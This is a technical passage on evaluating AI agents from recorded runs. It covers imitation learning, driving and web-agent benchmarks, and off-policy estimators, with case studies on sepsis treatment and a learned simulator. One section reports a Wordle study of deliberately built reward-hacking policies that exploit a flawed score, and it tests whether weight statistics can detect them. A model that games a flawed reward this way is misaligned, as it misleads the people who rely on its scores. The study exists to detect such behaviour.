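*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how many recorded runs a learner needs as runs get longer. It shows that the learner's shortfall in reward need not grow with the square of the run's length, even without new labels. For experts that never act at random, the result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, applies the same learned rule at every step, and trains with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to the expert's action. Under these conditions,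 the bound on the shortfall grows only in proportion to the run's length, and it doesn't grow at all if the total reward for a run has a fixed range. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs did not increase the shortfall when rewards were put on a common scale.

This is compatible with the T²ε bound, because a learner with a given mistake rate on the expert's states can still lose that much. But under Foster and colleagues' conditions, longer runs also give the learner more to learn from, which lowers the mistake rate. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss can again grow with the square of the run's length. An evaluator who receives a finished agent and its score on recorded situations usually doesn't know whether its training met these conditions.

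A learner can also do badly for reasons other than compounding errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied why robots that learn from demonstrations often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, switching to a demonstrator who relied only on the current situation made much more difference than measures against compounding errors, even though the usual explanation is that looking less often limits those errors. Human demonstrators remember what they did earlier, but the robots saw only the last two camera images. A recorded situation that leaves out what the demonstrator remembered is therefore not the full state, and a test built on it may mark a sensible action as wrong.

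### Driving

Developers of self-driving software often publish both kinds of score for the same system, so the two can be compared directly. In open-loop tests, the software plans a path from a recorded moment, and the traditional score is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. In closed-loop tests, a simulator carries out the plan. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that distance scores often fail to measure collision avoidance, progress along the route, or recovery from the software's own mistakes.

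*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks and gives several reasons why their scores can disagree. NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark, scores a single four-second plan. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, tests driving on 220 simulated routes. Driving slightly too slowly has very little effect on the score over four seconds, but over a whole route it may cause the car to miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

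Other road users also behave differently in the two benchmarks. In NAVSIM, they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car cuts in front of another car, the other car carries on as before, whereas in Bench2Drive it may brake hard or swerve. A very cautious car can do well in NAVSIM by keeping its distance from everyone, but then get stuck in simulated traffic because it never pulls into a gap. Bench2Drive also requires the software to turn its plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, which is another source of error.

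Distance from the human's path was a poor guide to closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simple network matched the best distance scores of its time using only the car's speed and acceleration, without seeing the road. In their comparison of seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and the Bench2Drive driving score, where −1 would be perfect agreement because a smaller distance is better. The correlation calculated from the figures in their table is −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is clearly different from zero.

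NAVSIM replaces distance with a score for safety and progress. Its formula is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort (not the ratio C above) and EP for progress. Wang and colleagues found 15 systems with published results, eight of which had both scores.

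| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and the two benchmarks agree on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs. But all three reversals are among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores. Within that group of ten pairs, the correlation falls to 0.6, so NAVSIM is less useful for choosing between strong systems than the overall figure suggests. Some of this may be noise, because most of the driving scores come from single evaluations and a system's score varies by about 5 points between evaluations. The gaps in the reversed pairs are between 6 and 9 points.

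SafeDrive drops from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which earns high safety marks in NAVSIM but leads to penalties for slow driving in Bench2Drive. This explanation is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive's rules behind these scores counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two systems that overtook it. It beat both on collisions, drivable area and time to collision as well, and all eight systems had near-perfect comfort scores, so no reweighting of these parts could have predicted the reversal, just as no choice of w could put agent B ahead of agent A.

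Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding them, and such small differences give little to predict from.

The eight systems also differ in architecture, sensors and training data. Open-loop scores are more informative within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a study from the self-driving company Waymo in which researchers trained a single architecture with increasing amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law, so a developer could use one to estimate how the other would change. The relationship did not hold across architectures, probably because versions of the same model make similar choices and so reach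 similar states, while a new architecture may fail in states the old one never reached.

### Web agents

A recorded website contains only the pages that someone saved. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, stores portions of each site along with the path a human annotator took. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, point out that an agent can only follow the annotator's path through such a site. If the annotator found a flight through a menu and the agent tries the search box instead, the page of search results isn't in the record, so the agent gets no credit for a route that would have worked.

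Recorded pages can also make an agent look better than it is. If the test moves on to the annotator's next page after a wrong click, the agent fails only one step, though on the live site the same mistake might have made it fail the whole task. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and an evaluator can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Recorded situations also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference path. They then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

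Operator often rechecked what the task required and corrected its own search filters. It explored the sites at length and took 2.6 times as many steps as a human on the tasks it completed. A test that only lets the agent follow the annotator's path can't measure this kind of recovery. The agents' average success rate was 31.6 percentage points lower on medium tasks, which took a human six to ten steps, than on easy tasks, which took up to five. It was another 15.4 points lower on longer tasks. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but longer tasks also contain more requirements that an agent can miss.

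Xue and colleagues contrast their lower success rates with the rates of around 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager, an older benchmark. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop isn't evidence about recorded pages. Its tasks were easier (an agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample), and its automatic judge was too lenient. Xue and colleagues did not test the six agents on the old recorded pages, so their study doesn't measure how much the recordings distort scores.

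Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen steeply. In April 2026, Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard of published results, listed several agents at 90% or more, led by Browser Use at 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0%. Their developers used different automatic judges, so the order means little. One of the judges that Xue and colleagues tested overrated Operator by 10.5 points compared with human judges. An error that large could easily reverse the order of 97% and 93%, but it is too small to explain a rise from 61% to more than 90%.

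Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, has a much lower best score of 42.33%. Its maintainers have paused updates, and the newest model listed, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. GPT-5 achieved the best score with the SeeAct software but scored only 32.00% in another entry.

### When recorded situations are good enough

A test on recorded situations works well when each task takes a single step and the agent's choices can't affect which situations come next, such as sorting one email into a folder, as long as the records resemble current cases.

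For longer tasks, recorded situations are most reliable when the new agent behaves almost exactly like the one that produced them. Kakade and Langford considered a new policy that copies the old one except at a small share α of steps, where it follows some alternative. The gain measured on the old states grows in proportion to α, while the possible error from the change in states grows roughly with α². If a small enough change improves the score on the recorded states, it therefore also improves performance over whole runs.

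But the guarantee covers only very small changes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so roughly the next hundred steps count, and the alternative's largest gain or loss in any one state is ten times its average gain on the old states. The formula then guarantees an improvement only if the new policy departs from the old one at fewer than about one step in 1,900. This is a worst case, and larger changes are often harmless, but replacing an agent's language model will usually change far more steps than that.

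The driving results suggest that developers can use recorded situations to discard weak candidates and compare versions of one model. Developers have less reason to rely on recorded situations when the remaining candidates perform similarly or have different designs. Wang and colleagues recommend recalibrating open-loop scores as results on both recorded situations and whole runs become available for more systems, because a relationship that held for older systems may not hold for new ones.

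Evaluators can also check whether their own agent's mistakes compound by borrowing a step from DAgger. They save one random step from each of the agent's runs and ask an expert what the agent should have done there. In the example with a mistake rate of 0.001, an agent that keeps going wrong after its first mistake would disagree with the expert in about 5 of 100 saved steps. In 100 steps from the expert's runs, it would disagree in 0.1 on average. If the agent disagrees with the expert about as often in its own runs as in the expert's, its mistakes probably don't compound much.

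This check measures how often the agent goes wrong, but not how much damage each mistake does. Agent A's missing backup would count as a single disagreement in a long run, and a random sample of steps would probably not include it. To find out how much damage it did, the evaluator has to follow the run to the end.

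## Estimating a new agent's results from another agent's runs

Following every run to its end takes time, and some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once. But developers often have thousands of finished runs by an agent already in use. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well a new agent would do, without letting it act. The older agent (or person) followed the logging policy, and the new agent follows the target policy. The method estimates J(π), the target policy's expected total reward over whole runs, so unlike a test on recorded situations, it can account for setup decisions.

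### What the records must contain

For each step, the records need to contain what the agent saw, what it did and what reward followed. Many methods also need the logging policy's probability of choosing that action. The analyst then shows the target policy the same history and calculates how likely it is to choose the same action, without having to carry the action out.

The recorded action must be the one that took effect, which isn't always the one the agent wrote. Liu and colleagues describe a run in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, in which an agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1". The agent was already there, so the game did not offer that command, and the software substituted "go to cabinet 1". An analyst who used the agent's text would wrongly conclude that going to the garbage can leads to the cabinet.

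When the records come from people's decisions, nobody knows the exact probability of each choice, so the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the recorded choices. The estimates will be wrong if people acted on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked.

### Reweighting whole runs

Write π for the target policy and b for the logging policy. If we divide p(τ | π), the probability of a run under π, by p(τ | b), the factors for the starting state and the environment cancel, because all agents share them. Only the agents' choices remain:

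w(τ) = [π(a₁ | h₁) / b(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) / b(a₂ | h₂)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / b(a_T | h_T)]

This is the importance weight of run τ. Since p(τ | π) = w(τ) × p(τ | b), the value of the target policy is

J(π) = Σ p(τ | b) × w(τ) × R(τ)

The right side is an average over runs that the logging policy produces, so the analyst can estimate it from n recorded runs:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ

Here wᵢ and Rᵢ are the weight and total reward of run i. The analyst doesn't need to know how the environment works. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many sets of records, if the logging policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. This condition is called coverage. If the new agent uses a tool that the old one never used, reweighting the old runs can't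 make up for the missing ones.

For a small example, suppose that a server always avoids a crisis if the agent takes a backup and always has one if it doesn't. In 100 recorded runs, agent B took a backup 90 times and succeeded in 81 of those runs. It succeeded in 4 of the other 10. The target policy takes a backup only half the time, but otherwise acts like B. Runs with a backup therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and runs without one get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is

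(81 × 0.556 + 4 × 5) / 100 = 65%

This matches the earlier result for B taking over after agent A's setup. But four runs now account for 20 of the 65 percentage points, and one more success among the runs without a backup would have raised the estimate to 70%.

### How many runs the records are worth

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted runs that the weighted ones are worth:

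n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all n runs have equal weight, and it is close to 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. In the backup example, the 100 runs have an effective sample size of 36.

The problem is much worse for longer runs. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps. The target picks its preferred action with probability 0.9, while the logging policy picks each with probability 0.5. The target's most common run, in which it picks its preferred action every time, occurs 12% of the time under the target but only about once in a million runs under the logging policy. That run's weight is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000.

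An analyst can predict the effective sample size by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight. At each step the ratio is 1.8 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, so its average square is (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. Over 20 steps the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about half a run.

The effective sample size calculated from actual records can't fall below 1, and it is often too optimistic. In about four out of five sets of 10,000 records, no run contains 19 or 20 preferred actions, although 39% of the target's own runs do. A typical set contains two runs with 18, and the formula gives about 8 rather than one half because the runs with the largest weights are missing. So while a low effective sample size is a clear warning, a higher one doesn't prove that the records cover what the target would do.

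Jiang and Xie give a general bound in which the possible error is proportional to the square root of cᵀ/n, where c is the largest ratio allowed at any single step and T is the number of steps. To keep cᵀ small over a long run, c must be close to 1 + 1/T. For 20 steps, c can be at most about 1.05, so the new agent would have to behave almost exactly like the old one.

### Weighting each step, and normalising the weights

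The analyst can improve the estimator without new data. What an agent does at step 15 can't change a reward it received at step 5, so each reward needs to be weighted only by the ratios up to its own step. This per-step version is still unbiased and usually varies less. In the 20-step example, the 10,000 records are worth about 840 runs for a reward at step 5 and 71 for a reward at step 10. They are still worth only half a run for a reward at step 20, so the per-step version doesn't help on tasks where the only reward is for success at the end.

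Self-normalised estimators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. In the typical set of 10,000 records described above, the weights average 0.64, although their expected average is 1. If every recorded run had succeeded, the plain estimator would give a success rate of 64%, while the self-normalised one would give 100%. A self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded rewards. It is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of records grows.

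Self-normalised weighting is usually worth the bias it introduces. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimation methods in eight simulated environments, mostly small games and grids, and checked the estimates against 10,000 runs of each target policy. Self-normalised weighting tended to be more accurate than unbiased weighting and to need less data.

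### A test in Wordle

Estimates for a language model can be checked in the same way if the task is small enough. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with a half-billion-parameter model playing Wordle from a list of 156 words. The logging policy played 2,000 games and guessed at random 15% of the time, so every word had some chance of being guessed. The author used these games to estimate how other policies would score, then ran those policies to check the estimates. The scoring measure was flawed because it gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than in the right one.

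Some of the policies were reward hackers, meaning they scored higher on the flawed measure but played worse by a measure that rewards quick solutions. The author decided in advance to require an effective sample size of at least 5% of the records.

| Policy | Effective share of the 2,000 games | Estimated score | Score in real play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly changed | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
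| Trained on a flawed score, but not a hacker | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Degraded | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Improved by more training | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild reward hacker | 0% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Reward hacker that solved more games | 0% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe reward hacker | 0% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimates for the three policies above the threshold had errors of about 0.01. Below it, two estimates were exactly right and one was off by 0.12, but an analyst without the last column couldn't have known which estimates were right.

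All three hackers had effective sample sizes below the threshold, meaning the records didn't cover their behavior well enough. One of them had looked like an improvement, solving 64.5% of games compared with the logging policy's 58.0%. But a low effective sample size doesn't identify hacking, because the policy that had really improved also failed the threshold, while the degraded one passed. A harmless policy was then built whose weights varied about as much as those of the hacker that solved more games. None of six statistics based on the weights met the preset standard for distinguishing hacking from distance from the logging policy.

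These results come from one small model and one random seed. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, so the three hackers were instead trained to imitate a scripted player. All three exploited the same flawed measure. Hackers that emerge in ordinary training might stay closer to the old policy.

Combining per-step weights with normalisation can also give wrong estimates when some games end early. If those games drop out of the later sums, the games still in progress count for too much. In the study, this error gave 0.48 to 0.51 for the mildly changed policy instead of about 0.40. Keeping each finished game's last weight in the sums, with a reward of zero, fixes this.

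### Fitted value functions

Whole-run weighting treats every sequence of actions as a separate case, even when different sequences pass through the same states. Jiang and Xie show how this wastes data, using an environment with one state and two actions, which the logging policy picks between at random. We can soon learn from the records what each action earns, and that is enough to evaluate any policy. But if the target policy always picks the same action, whole-run weighting uses only the runs in which the logging policy happened to pick that action at every step, or one in 2ᵀ for runs of T steps.

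Fitted Q evaluation avoids this by estimating the target policy's Q(s, a), its expected total reward after action a in state s. The analyst cuts the runs into single steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Starting from Q̂₀ = 0, the analyst computes for every recorded step

y = r + Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

where the sum goes over the actions a′ that the target might take next and is zero if the run has ended. A regression model then learns to predict y from s and a, and its predictions become Q̂ₖ. After enough rounds, the analyst averages the predictions over the recorded starting states and the target's first actions, which gives an estimate of J(π).

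For the servers, the first round estimates how often each repair leads directly to success. A later round can estimate the value of skipping a backup from the crises that followed and what the target agent would do in them. Each round traces the consequences back one more step, until they reach the setup decision.

Fitted Q evaluation doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, and it can combine the start of one run with the end of another. But it needs the recorded states to be complete, whereas whole-run weighting can use the full history instead. Fitted Q evaluation also needs records of the states and actions that the target would produce, and a suitable regression model. Jiang and Xie point out that the model often has to be able to represent the results of the intermediate rounds as well as the true values, because any error in one round becomes part of the data for the next.

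For a language agent, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the regression model generalises from one text to another.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimators start from fitted values and use weighted records to correct them. For each recorded run, the analyst computes

V̂(s₁) + Σ w₁:ₜ × [rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

and averages the result over all runs. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target's choice of action, and w₁:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The part in square brackets measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the fitted values predicted.

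The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the fitted values are correct. When the weights are correct, the corrections remove the errors in the fitted values on average. When the fitted values are correct, the bracketed terms average zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate also tends to vary less than one from plain weighting, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, not the full rewards. Over long runs, the weights can still grow so large that a few prediction errors dominate the estimate. Analysts can normalise these weights too, which again adds a small bias.

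No method was consistently the best in Voloshin and colleagues' experiments. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and weighting came within 10% of the best method in 30.0% of conditions, fitted Q evaluation alone in 23.7%, and the best pure weighting method in 4.7%. Every method did worse on long runs. When the two policies differed greatly and there were few records, fitted values tended to do better than weighting, and hybrids caught up as the number of records grew. Hybrids did better when the regression model was badly suited to the task.

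### Sepsis treatment

These methods suit hospital records because doctors can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients just to measure it. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments, and a separate model picks the one with the highest predicted value, favoring predictions on which its two halves agree. The researchers restricted the language model's output so that they could calculate the exact probability of each treatment, but they had to estimate the doctors' probabilities.

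The reward was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died, with a small discount for each step. On 500 patients whose records were not used in training, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the doctors. The difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300.

But those 500 patients had an effective sample size of only 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had already limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit those limits. The untrained language model had an effective sample size of 2.1, with 89% of its ratios at the limits. Even a numerical model trained only to imitate the doctors reached 2.5, because small differences at each decision multiplied over a patient's stay.

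The estimates for other policies show how unstable the results were.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| New policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Earlier type of reinforcement learning policy | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The two methods disagree even on the sign for the last two policies, and −1.498 is impossible on a scale from −1 to 1.

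Pei and colleagues trust a result more when both methods agree, and here both favor the new policy. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the doubly robust estimate starts from the same fitted values as the other method. Those values put the new policy 0.118 ahead of the doctors, and the weighted corrections add another 0.096 to the gap. The correction for the doctors uses all 500 patients and shows that the doctors' fitted values were about 0.10 too low, an error nearly as large as the new policy's fitted advantage. The new policy's correction depends mostly on a few patients, and the 95% interval leaves out any error from refitting the models.

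At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers mixed each new policy with the local doctors' behavior to keep the weights from becoming extreme. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Mixing made the estimate more reliable, but it applies to more cautious policies than the ones the researchers designed.

### Why language agents make the weights worse

The sepsis policy chose among 25 actions, but a language agent can write almost anything. The probability of its text is the product of the probabilities of many tokens (words or parts of words), so the weights can become extremely large or close to zero within a single step. In the runs that Liu and colleagues studied, the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰ on a benchmark where scores lie between 0 and 1.

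An agent can phrase the same search command in many ways, and the probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all these phrasings. Nobody can list every phrasing, so Liu and colleagues used the probability of one standard wording. Their logging agents also always chose their most likely output, so strictly speaking, every other output had zero probability and the records did not meet the coverage condition.

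For many commercial models, developers can't obtain the probabilities. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proposes a method for single responses that doesn't need them. People have scored some of the old model's responses, and an automatic judge has scored responses from both models. The method averages the judge's scores for the new model, then corrects that average using the judge's errors on the old responses that people scored. Old responses count more in this correction if they are closer in meaning to the new model's responses.

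This avoids a failure of ordinary doubly robust estimation that is easy to miss. When nearly all the ratios are close to zero, the correction almost disappears and the result is little more than the judge's uncorrected average. Xiang and colleagues obtained more accurate results than with the older methods in tests on synthetic data and real evaluation tasks. But responses with similar wording can have very different effects. "Delete the backup" and "don't delete the backup" may have similar numerical representations, though only the first leads to data loss. The method also scores finished responses and doesn't estimate how an environment would react over many steps.

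### A learned simulator for language agents

If the records can't be reweighted, an analyst can train a simulator on them and let the new agent act inside it. Liu and colleagues built one called ADWM. It uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting with random noise and removing it in stages.

Training starts with 256 to 744 recorded runs, depending on the benchmark. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. The diffusion model learns to use the history and the latest action to generate the numbers for the next observation. Smaller models learn to predict the reward and whether the run has ended. For each new agent, the researchers also train an adapter that converts the 64 numbers into inputs the agent's language model can read.

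A simulated run starts from a recorded opening. The new agent reads the adapted state and chooses an action, and the simulator generates the next state in 50 rounds of noise removal. The two alternate until the simulator predicts that the run has ended, up to a limit of 30 steps. The estimate is an average over 32 such runs, or 64 for one of the agents. The new agent never acts in the real environment, but its language model still has to run, and language models used about 70% of the computing time in the experiments.

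The researchers tested ADWM on ALFWorld, the online store WebShop, a science game called ScienceWorld and the question-answering test HotpotQA. None of the evaluated agents had produced any of the training records. The researchers made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, and measured each version's real results in 64 to 128 runs. The rank correlation between estimated and real results was between 0.67 and 0.90 in five such tests, and 0.81 in a sixth that combined two HotpotQA agents and their versions. Older methods did much worse on average, but they were at a disadvantage because the weighting methods had to use the approximate probabilities described above, and fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, whatever it would really do.

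Ranking these versions is also easy, because an agent that acts at random more often nearly always does worse. Ranking them by their share of random actions does as well as ADWM on HotpotQA and WebShop and better in the other three single-agent tests. A harder and more useful test would compare many different agents with similar success rates. Liu and colleagues note that few suitable agents are publicly available.

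The estimated success rates themselves were far too high.

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld agent, real result | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| ALFWorld agent, estimate | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.778 |
| WebShop agent, real result | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| WebShop agent, estimate | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.459 | 0.458 |

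An ALFWorld agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded in 72 real runs, but the simulator gave it a value of 0.778. Another ALFWorld agent scored 0.153 in reality and 0.554 in simulation. The researchers repeated successful runs five times in the training data and gave each simulated run the highest score predicted at any step, and both choices may contribute to these overestimates. A developer who wants to know whether an agent does harm in fewer than one run in a thousand needs the rate itself, which a ranking of agents can't provide.

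The rankings also depended on chance. With a single random seed, the correlation for the ALFWorld agent in the table ranged from −0.50 to 1.00, so the published figures use estimates averaged over five seeds. The researchers varied the seed only in the simulated runs and trained each simulator once, so the spread doesn't show how much a newly trained simulator would differ. They also found no consistent link between a simulator's error on held-out records and the accuracy of its estimates, so a developer can't choose a good simulator by that error alone.

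ADWM's theory also has a problem. ADWM steers each simulated observation toward futures in which the new agent's later actions are likely. On a real website, the page that follows a click doesn't depend on what the agent tends to do afterwards. Liu and colleagues argue that, with a perfectly trained model, the steering reproduces the new agent's runs exactly. But their derivation drops the logging policy's probabilities. When these are included, the steering term is the same for every possible next observation, so it has no effect. Removing the steering did lower the WebShop correlation from 0.90 to 0.30, so it may be useful in practice, but the proof doesn't show why.

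### When the environment changes in response to the agent

Importance weighting works because the environment's factors cancel, which happens only if the same action in the same state has the same probability of leading to each outcome for both agents. Fitted values and learned simulators rely on the same assumption. Changes within a run don't violate it, because they are reflected in the next state, as when an agent deletes a file. The assumption fails when one run changes the conditions for later runs, as when booking agents make reservations that nobody keeps and restaurants start to overbook in response.

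*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that does one job a day. It earns a reward of 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and lowers both rewards on later days. If each day of running lowers both rewards by 1%, then after 23 days of running, the robot would earn 7.94 by running and 6.35 by walking. Running therefore looks better on any given day in the records, even though a robot that had always walked would still earn 8. An analyst who assumed that running didn't cause the decline would also wrongly predict that a walking robot's rewards will keep falling.

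Chandak and colleagues allow the environment to change but assume that the way it changes is fixed. More exactly, a policy's expected result in the next run may depend only on its result in the current run and on which policy acts in the current run. Their method uses importance weights twice. One set of weights estimates what the target would have earned in run i + 1, given the conditions at that time. The weight of run i then corrects for the fact that the logging policy helped to create those conditions:

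expected next result under π = average of wᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁(π)

The analyst fits a curve that predicts each result from the one before it, then uses the curve to forecast how the target would do if it stayed in use. Ordinary regression would give a biased curve because the earlier results are noisy estimates, so the analyst uses a modified form that corrects for this.

In simulations based on practical applications, the method often gave significantly better forecasts than earlier methods. But it multiplies weights over two runs, which in the 20-step example would raise the largest weight from about 127,000 to about 16 billion. The method therefore suits short runs and small changes in policy.

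The assumption can also fail. Two robots may earn the same reward today, one because its motors are worn and the other because its battery is low. By tomorrow the second will have recharged, but the first will still be slow. Chandak and colleagues therefore also allow forecasts based on several past results, which can help distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary one.

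## Situations missing from the records, and how to test them

The importance weight of a whole run is the product of one ratio per step, including steps where the choice makes no difference to the result. Marginalised importance sampling weights visits to states instead, so all the paths that lead into a state share one weight. This makes long records far more useful, but only for states that the logging policy visited. The evaluator needs extra trials for other states, and some of those states may still end up without a score.

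### Weighting visits instead of runs

The weight of action a in state s is

w(s, a) = [d(s | π) / d(s | b)] × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

The first ratio compares how often the target policy π and the logging policy b visit the state. The second compares how likely they are to take the action once they are there. From n recorded runs, the estimate of the target's value is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × Σ w(s, a) × r

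where the sum goes over every step of every run, and r is the reward at that step.

In the earlier example with 20 steps and two actions, the target picks its preferred action with probability 0.9, and the logging policy picks it with probability 0.5. Suppose that only the first choice matters. The preferred action is to take a backup, which keeps the server calm, and skipping the backup leads to a crisis. The other 19 choices are trivial, such as which log file to tidy first, and success depends only on whether the server ends up calm or in crisis.

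Whole-run weighting still multiplies all 20 ratios, as if every choice had mattered, so 10,000 records give an effective sample size of about half a run. With marginalised weights, the analyst only needs to know that the target ends up calm in 90% of runs and the logging policy in 50%. Every calm run gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and every crisis run gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, regardless of which of the 524,288 possible sequences of later choices it contains. The average squared weight falls from about 19,800 to 1.64, and the same 10,000 records give an effective sample size of about 6,100 runs.

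The target has never run, so the analyst must estimate its visit frequencies from the records. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, do this one step at a time. They begin with the recorded starting states, which have the same distribution for both policies. For each state, they weight each recorded transition out of it by the ratio for the single action taken, which gives the share of the target's visits that continue to each next state. They then repeat the calculation from those next states until the end of the run.

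Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, developed an earlier version for tasks that continue indefinitely. They look for state weights such that, over all recorded transitions into a state, the previous state's weight times the action ratio averages to the state's own weight.

Their example shows how much this can help. An agent moves around a circle of states. The logging policy usually steps clockwise, and the target policy steps counterclockwise just as often. In the long run both visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and the weight is just the ratio for a single action. If each policy moves in its usual direction 90% of the time, the average squared weight is 8.1. Weighting whole runs of 20 steps would raise it to about 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

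Xie and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of their method is at most proportional to T³/n if the state and action ratios stay below fixed limits and there are enough records. Doubling the run length therefore requires at most about eight times as many records. With whole-run weights, going from 20 to 40 steps in the example would require about 19,800 times as many.

### When the state is the whole text

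When a language agent's state is the whole text so far, each state has only one path into it, because a different path would have left a different text. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, show what this does to the state ratio:

d(sₜ | π) / d(sₜ | b) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) / b(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]

Marginalised weights were meant to avoid this same product of ratios. In the backup example, two calm runs in which the agent tidied its log files in a different order no longer get the same weight. Xie and colleagues' bound still holds, but it is proportional to the largest state ratio, which now grows exponentially with run length.

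Cai and colleagues calculate that if the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the variance of the weight after t tokens is e^(tσ²) − 1. If the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability of each token (σ = 0.1), the variance is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000.

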